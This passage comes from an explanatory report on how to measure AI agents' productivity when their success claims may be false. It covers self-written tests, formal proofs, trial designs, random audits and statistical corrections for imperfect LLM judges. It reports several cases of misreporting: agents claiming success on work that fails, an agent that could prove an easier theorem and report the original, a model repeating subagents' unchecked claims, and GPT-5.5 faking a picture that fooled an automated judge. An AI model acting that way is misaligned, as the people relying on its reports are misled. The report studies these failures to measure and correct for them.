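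When a company knows which defect it is looking for, a fixed rule may work better than a language model. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) planted one defect, such as an outdated snapshot, in each of 24 files of evidence about computer networks. A rule-based checker rejected all 24, while two LLM verifiers accepted them all. Both methods accepted six files without defects. But the researchers had written the rules for the four kinds of defect they planted, and the rules might miss other kinds. The LLM verifiers ran on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, which were not leading models.

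### When the check repeats the agent's mistake

Agents often write and run their own tests before they report success. These tests can catch slips, but if the agent misunderstood the request, the code and the tests may reflect the same misunderstanding. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write tests from a specification, then ran the tests on a correct program written by a human and on incorrect programs. Depending on the model, 30% to 56% of the test suites accepted the correct program, and 13% to 84% rejected an incorrect one. The 13% was for Fable 5, whose tests were run on incorrect programs it had written itself. Its tests rejected the correct program more often than that, even allowing for the tenth of its test suites that would not run. One would expect this if the model's tests and programs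 shared the same mistakes, but the 13% comes from only seven projects.

An agent's own passing tests are weak evidence that its code works. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend a program, agents passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when their own final test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed. Some tests pass even when the code doesn't work. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that processes email. The test checked that the function returned zero and changed nothing in one situation. It still passed after the researchers replaced the whole function with a single line that returned zero.

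Realistic use can expose problems that tests miss. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents recreated existing tools, including `make`, which builds other software. The new version of `make` passed all of the agents' tests, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on real software revealed missing features that took about another week to implement and debug.

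A second agent can help check a success claim if it works from the original request. If it reads the first agent's code, tests or explanation, it may adopt the same misunderstanding. *Who Verifies the Builder?* warns that two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake even when they work separately. The second agent may also repeat a claim without checking it, and Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can do this with its subagents.

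Adding more reviewers helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, all three will miss only 0.8%, but if they all miss the same errors, three are no better than one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) proposes that experts audit a random sample of the claims that agent reviewers accept, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. The error rate found in the audit could also help correct a productivity estimate.

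### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a claim to have proved something can be checked with little effort and without trusting whoever made it. A proof written in the programming language Lean is precise enough for a small program, the kernel, to check every step, and an agent's confident language has no effect on the result. Translating a proof into such a language could once take months or even years, according to Scientific American. AI has now made the translation practical enough that *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow.

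Epoch AI requires formal proofs in a benchmark of open mathematical problems. The alternative was to ask for answers that a program could test, such as a particular graph or polynomial, but those tests sometimes accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones.

The checker itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean accept a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. Anthropic's real formal proof is 13 million lines long. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Such bugs are a much smaller problem than errors in ordinary tests, because one fix protects every proof checked afterwards.

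A harder problem is that Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one somebody meant to prove, as lecture notes from MIT (2026) point out. An agent could prove an easier theorem and report success on the original one. A tool called Comparator reduces this risk. It confirms that the agent's theorem matches a trusted statement, limits which assumptions the proof may use, and then has the kernel check the proof (*Humanize Olympiad Agents*, 2026). Somebody still has to make sure that the trusted statement is right, but that usually means reading a short statement and its definitions instead of the whole proof.

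In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for some of the results. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before readers rely on it, and that nobody had yet done them systematically for these papers. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, posed in 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who saw that the code passed the checker could easily assume that it covered the whole conjecture.

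## Which study designs and statistical corrections work?

The most useful way to correct for false success claims is to have people check a random sample of claims and adjust the productivity estimate accordingly. Better trial design can keep some errors out of the data, and statistical methods can combine a few hundred human checks with thousands of automatic ones. But every remedy takes time or money, and none can account for failures that nobody can recognize.

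### Setting the standard before work starts

If researchers define what counts as finished before work on a task starts, neither the developer nor the agent can decide afterwards that a partial result is good enough. For the order-download feature described earlier, one criterion might be that a customer with 400 orders gets all 400. The criteria can be wrong, though, and writing them takes time and is hard for exploratory work, where people discover what they need as they go.

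Researchers can catch some of those mistakes by testing the criteria. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied agents that wrote simulated radiology records, such as a summary of who had been told about a finding. For each scenario, they scripted one correct performance and one typical mistake, then confirmed that their scoring program passed the first and failed the second. An answer key in *The Checking Problem* contained the kind of error such tests look for. It wrongly treated a client as large enough to meet the thresholds in a financial regulation. Two models lost points for giving the right answer, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. The author noticed only because the result seemed implausible.

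Assessors may also be harsher or more lenient when they know that an agent did the work. Hiding the author's name helps, but the style of the code can still reveal the agent. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) suggests also changing the naming, formatting or structure in ways that do not affect what the code does. This takes extra work and erases real differences in readability, so it is better suited to testing whether code works than whether it is easy to maintain. Disguising the code also does not help assessors catch defects they would miss in human code.

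Even a trial that mainly measures speed should score quality separately. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) scored accuracy and time as administrators managed rules about access to company systems. Those with an agent were more accurate, and with accuracy held constant they finished 43% faster. Holding accuracy constant is a little risky, because the agent affects accuracy, and people who reach the same score with and without it may differ in skill. Reporting accuracy and time separately avoids that problem.

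### Counting all the time and every task

A trial that times only the person doing the task leaves out the time other people spend reviewing the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a company where each reviewer's load roughly doubled as AI-written work increased, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company measured success by merged pull requests per engineer, which showed neither trend.

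*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which reviews took longer when reviewers could see patches that an AI had written in response to their comments, apparently because they felt they had to check the patches too. The increase disappeared in a second trial, when the team collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen. Recording everyone's time reveals such effects, but it is expensive and somewhat intrusive, and it still leaves out customers and others whom the study can't reach.

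A follow-up window catches defects that surface after delivery, but it delays the result. Only about half of the fixes that appear within 30 days come in the first week, so a month seems a sensible minimum for code. Researchers need to apply the same window to work done by hand. They also need to tell repairs from ordinary activity, because a busy project produces more changes of every kind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* did this by comparing bug fixes with new features, which served as a placebo outcome (one that defects should not affect).

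*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for studies that link what reviewers knew about an AI-written change to its later defects and maintenance. Such studies could show which evidence helps reviewers, but they would not count undetected defects.

Researchers should also analyze every task they assigned, including those that people abandoned. Suppose developers get ten tasks with AI and ten without. With AI they finish all ten in 20 hours. Without it they finish seven in 14 hours and give up on the other three after an hour each. Comparing only finished tasks gives two hours per task in both groups and no speedup. Dividing all the hours by the number of finished tasks gives 2.0 hours with AI and 2.4 without, a speedup of 1.2. That is probably still too low, since people tend to abandon the longest tasks. The main difficulty is keeping track of people who have lost interest, and the method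 can't account for tasks that nobody submitted.

### What to randomize

Many developers now refuse to work without AI, or withhold the tasks where they would miss it most, as happened in METR's second trial. Others run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took. How much these problems matter depends on what the researchers randomize.

| Unit | Refusal to work without AI | Parallel agents | Main weakness |
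|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | People withhold or abandon tasks that suit AI | Hard to divide a person's time between tasks | Repairs can end up in the other group |
| Developers | People who rely on AI decline to join | Manageable if the study counts all their hours and output | Needs many people |
| Teams | Individuals may use AI secretly | Manageable in the same way, and the count includes reviewers on the team | Most companies have few teams |
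| Model versions | Little reason to refuse, since everyone has an AI | Depends on whether each person or each task gets a version | No comparison with work by hand |

METR expects that randomizing developers would reduce the selection of tasks but worsen the selection of people, and that it would make real effects harder to detect. Tasks by the same person tend to resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information. If each person does *k* tasks and a share ρ of the variation in results comes from differences between people:

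effective number of tasks = actual number / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

METR's second trial had about 800 tasks from 57 developers, or about 14 each. If METR had randomized developers instead of tasks, and the correlation between outcomes for the same developer (ρ) were 0.2, those 800 tasks would have provided only as much information as about 220 independent ones. Randomizing teams usually loses even more information, because a company with 800 tasks might have only eight teams.

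When people run agents in parallel, measuring a working week makes more sense than measuring a single task. Suppose a developer runs three agents from nine until three and finishes three tasks. Adding up the elapsed times gives 18 hours, and counting only the minutes spent typing might give one hour. The useful figure is three verified tasks in six hours of work. Researchers could randomly assign each developer's weeks to AI or no AI, but a task begun in a week with AI might be finished in a week without it.

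Randomizing which model version people use is probably the most practical design when they no longer want to work by hand, and METR used it in the fixed-task pilot. It can also give a rough comparison with unaided work if an older trial compared the earlier model with unaided work. If the earlier model made people 1.2 times as fast as they were unaided, and the new one makes them 1.8 times as fast as the earlier one did, the combined speedup is about 2.2, provided both trials involved similar people and tasks. Comparing versions also does little to detect hidden failures that both models produce at the same rate.

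METR has also proposed shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. People may tolerate a week without AI more easily than several months, but a short trial leaves less time for defects to appear.

### Randomizing the check

A trial could give everyone the same agent and, each time it reports success, randomly choose one of three responses: the user accepts the claim, an automatic checker examines the result, or a person tests the result against criteria written in advance. Assessors who do not know which response was chosen would later audit tasks from all three groups. The researchers would also record all the human time spent on each task, including repairs over the next few months.

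This design would measure the inputs to the earlier cost formulas, such as how long a check takes, what share of false claims it catches and how much late repair it prevents. Nobody would have to work without AI. But the trial would deliberately let some unchecked work through, so it would suit drafts and internal tools better than medical records. Researchers would also have to record any claims people checked when they were supposed to accept them. The trial would show which checking rule works best with an agent, but it wouldn't measure how much time the agent saves over working by hand.

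A study comparing claims with and without a check does not need to be large. If 30% of claims are false and the check catches two thirds of them, about 60 claims per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in undetected false claims. If only 7% are false, each group would need about 320. Comparing total costs would take more claims, because a few very expensive repairs can dominate the average.

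If reviewers check only the claims in which the agent has least confidence, researchers must set the confidence cutoff before the trial. In *The Checking Problem*, when tools cited sources and stated their confidence, reviewers had to inspect 49% of the output to keep the remaining errors near 1%. Choosing the cutoff with hindsight lowered the apparent figure to 40%. For tools that stated no confidence, hindsight gave 37.5%, but a reviewer who couldn't tell where the errors were would have to inspect everything.

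Some experiments come close to this design. The trials of AI patches in code review randomized what reviewers saw, which changed how much they checked. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) randomly varied the AI reviewer output that people saw for nine pull requests. None of these experiments randomized whether anyone checked an agent's claim of success.

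Eminovic and colleagues varied the checking rule in a simulation without people. Six agents each worked through 91 versions of the radiology scenarios under three sets of safeguards. With only basic permissions, 19.4% of the runs contained a serious error. Adding fixed rules reduced this to 16.7%, a difference that could be chance, and adding an LLM checker as well reduced it to 13.2%. Because every agent did every task under every set of safeguards, differences in task difficulty could not explain the result. This design is harder to use with people, because they do a task faster the second time.

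About two thirds of the actions that the safeguards blocked would not have caused an error. The agents could revise blocked actions, and the researchers detected no drop in the number of tasks completed successfully. But they didn't measure human time, so the experiment can't show whether using the checks in a hospital would save people time overall.

The effect of checking is easy to misjudge without an experiment. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) followed agents through a series of tasks and found that those that had checked their work more often on earlier tasks were less likely to give a wrong or missing answer on the next one. Each standard deviation of extra checking was associated with 18% lower odds of such an error. A simple comparison over time would have suggested that checking does no good, because agents checked their work in 83% of the first ten tasks but only 68%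 of later ones, while errors fell slightly from 31% to 29%. The study adjusted for the model and the task, but agents that check more may also be more careful in other ways, and only randomization would rule that out.

### Auditing a random sample

An audit can correct a study that has already ended. Suppose agents reported success on 1,000 tasks. An auditor picks 100 of them at random, tests each result against its requirements and finds that 30 are false. The best estimate of the false share is 30%, and the 95% margin of error is:

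1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.09, or about 9 percentage points

The true share therefore probably lies between 21% and 39%. In the first worked example of the productivity formula, where every false success takes 90 minutes to repair, that range gives a speedup between 1.3 and 1.8. An analyst who believed the reports would have calculated 3.75, so even a rough audit greatly improves the estimate.

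Auditing 100 tasks at 20 minutes each takes about 33 hours. Narrowing the margin of error to 3 percentage points would require about 900 checks and 300 hours. If the auditor found no false claims in 100, the true share could be as high as about 3%. Auditors also make mistakes. If they catch only 80% of false claims and never mark a true claim as false, a measured share of 30% means the true share is 37.5%.

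A count of false claims can be misleading when tasks differ in size. Suppose that 80 of the 100 audited tasks would each take an hour by hand and 16 of those are false, while the other 20 would each take ten hours and 14 are false. Thirty percent of the claims are false, but they represent 156 of the 280 hours of work that the agents said they had done. To find the false share of the work, one weights each task by *h*, the time it would take by hand:

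false share of work = sum of *h* for the false claims / sum of *h* for all audited claims

The result is 56%, and anyone estimating hours saved should use this figure instead of the 30%. Estimates of *h* should be made before the audit, so that a failure cannot influence how big the task seems.

The weighted figure has a margin of error of about 15 points because it depends heavily on 20 large tasks. The auditor can reduce this margin by choosing 50 small tasks and 50 large ones at random. If the same share of claims in each group is false, the audit will find 10 false claims among the small tasks and 35 among the large ones. The total of 45 can't be read as a 45% overall rate, because the sample deliberately overrepresents large tasks. Weighting each group by its real share of the work gives 56% again, with a margin of about 10 points for the same number of checks.

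Auditing only suspicious claims is a common mistake when measuring how many claims are false. The text classifier described earlier could flag the most suspicious 10% of customer-service claims, about half of which would be false. A company that audited only those would conclude that half of its agents' claims were false, when the true share was about 7%. If it assumed that all the other claims were true, it would underestimate the share at 5%. A random audit of both groups gives the right answer, since 10% × 50% plus 90% × 2% is about 7%. Checking the flagged claims is still a good way to find failures to repair, but the auditor must also sample the rest to measure how common failures are.

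### Correcting an imperfect judge

When there are too many tasks for people to check, researchers often let an LLM judge decide which ones succeeded. If they know how often the judge is wrong, they can correct the total with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The apparent rate is the share of tasks that the judge passes. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it passes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it rejects. Suppose a judge passes 80% of an agent's tasks, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%:

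(0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73

To see why this works, suppose 73 of 100 tasks succeeded. The judge passes 95% of those, or about 69. It also wrongly passes 40% of the 27 failures, or about 11, for a total of 80.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They showed that a judge's raw score, like the benchmark scores described earlier, is too high for weak agents and too low for strong ones. For the judge in this example, the raw score switches from too high to too low at a true success rate of about 89%.

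In simulations with 1,000 tasks and 200 human labels, the usual confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The corrected intervals were also reliable there, but 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

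### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's *J*. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and one that guesses at random has a *J* of 0. In the example *J* is 0.55, so the formula nearly doubles any error in the apparent rate. If *J* were 0.1, it would multiply the error by ten.

Too few human labels can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried to correct a judge's estimates of how often models recommended items that did not exist in a catalog. For one dataset, the estimate of the judge's specificity used only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Setting negative results to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does, removes the impossible values but adds no information. That paper's confidence intervals are a better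 model because they account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates and for the fact that comments on the same scientific paper tend to be alike. A study of agents should likewise account for similarities among tasks from the same developer or project.

The most serious failure occurs when researchers measure an automated judge's errors on one agent and apply them to another. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes such a judge for the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. The developers tuned it to match human evaluators on four earlier models, which had completed 3.3% of projects to a professional standard. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and the human evaluators passed 8.33%.

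Those figures imply that the judge's specificity was at least about 97% on the earlier models and at most 88% on GPT-5.5. A correction based on the earlier models would have left most of the error in place. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D model in professional software to notice. The automated judge still ranked the AI models well, so it could track relative progress even though its absolute scores were far too high.

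The same problem can arise when a correction from one kind of work is applied to another. An agent's claim of success is also a test, and its specificity is the share of failures that the agent doesn't claim as successes. In Advani's data, specificity was about 55% for airline tasks and 97% for telecom tasks. Correcting the telecom claims with the airline figure would put the success rate at about 81%, which is lower than both the uncorrected claimed rate and the true rate of 89%.

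*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same error rates for two models can reverse their comparison. On a set of biology questions, one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another, but an LLM judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with the same error rates for both models, widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that firmly excluded the true difference. The judge was much worse at grading the better model, with a *J* of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for the other. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the new interval was too wide to be useful.

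### Combining many machine verdicts with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, does not need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Researchers take the judge's average over all the tasks, then subtract its average error in a random sample that people have also checked:

true rate ≈ judge's rate − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose an LLM judge passes 80% of 10,000 tasks. People check another 200 tasks, chosen at random, and find that 145 succeeded. The judge passes 138 of those and 22 of the 55 failures, for a total of 160. That is 15 more than the number that succeeded, or 7.5% of the sample, so the corrected estimate of the success rate on the 10,000 tasks is 80% − 7.5% = 72.5%.

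A variant called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

true rate ≈ human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

If λ is 0, the judge has no influence, and if λ is 1, the result is ordinary PPI. The best value here is about 0.67. All the methods that use the human labels give the same estimate in this example, but their precision differs:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
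|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 80% | 0.8 points |
| The 200 human checks alone | 72.5% | 6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 72.5% | 8 points |
| PPI or PPI++ | 72.5% | 5 points |

The raw score looks the most precise, but it is the only estimate that is wrong. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than the human checks alone because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out the direct evidence that 145 of the 200 tasks succeeded. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when people label a random selection of the same tasks.

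PPI narrows the margin by only a point here because the judge is poor. With a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, the margin would fall to about 3 points. Reaching that margin with human checks alone would take roughly 750 of them. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the Rogan–Gladen correction can beat human checks alone. It implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

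PPI can give the wrong answer when the tasks people checked have a different success rate from the tasks being studied. Suppose people checked tasks from a month when only half succeeded. The judge in the earlier example would have passed 67.5% of that month's tasks, 17.5 points too many. Subtracting 17.5 points from this month's 80% gives 62.5%, but the true rate is 73%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 73%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The Remote Labor Index shows how risky it is to assume this, so it is safer to draw a fresh random sample from the tasks being studied and use PPI.

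These corrections can still be unreliable when the labeled sample is small. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used PPI to rank models with human-quality labels for 5% of the questions. On two of its benchmarks, the intervals contained the true value about 89% of the time. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly identified the better model, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points when the true lead was 4.8, and most of its intervals did not contain the true value. When a judge is that poor, it makes sense to get more human checks or make a weaker claim.

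### What a productivity study should report

- The rule for when a task counts as done, who wrote it, and whether they did so before the work started.
- What the researchers randomized, how many people declined to take part, and how many tasks people withheld, abandoned or finished in each group.
- All human time, with separate totals for instructing agents, reviewing and repairing their work, and including the time of reviewers who did not do the task.
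- Reported, accepted and verified success as separate figures, with the same checks for work done by hand.
- The length of the follow-up window, and the reversals, defects and repair time found during it.
- How the auditors chose their sample, how many tasks they checked, and the false share by number of tasks and by hours of work, with margins of error.
- For any automatic judge, its sensitivity and specificity for each agent and kind of work, the number of human labels behind them, and the correction used.
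- The models and their versions, the dates, and how many agents each person ran at once.
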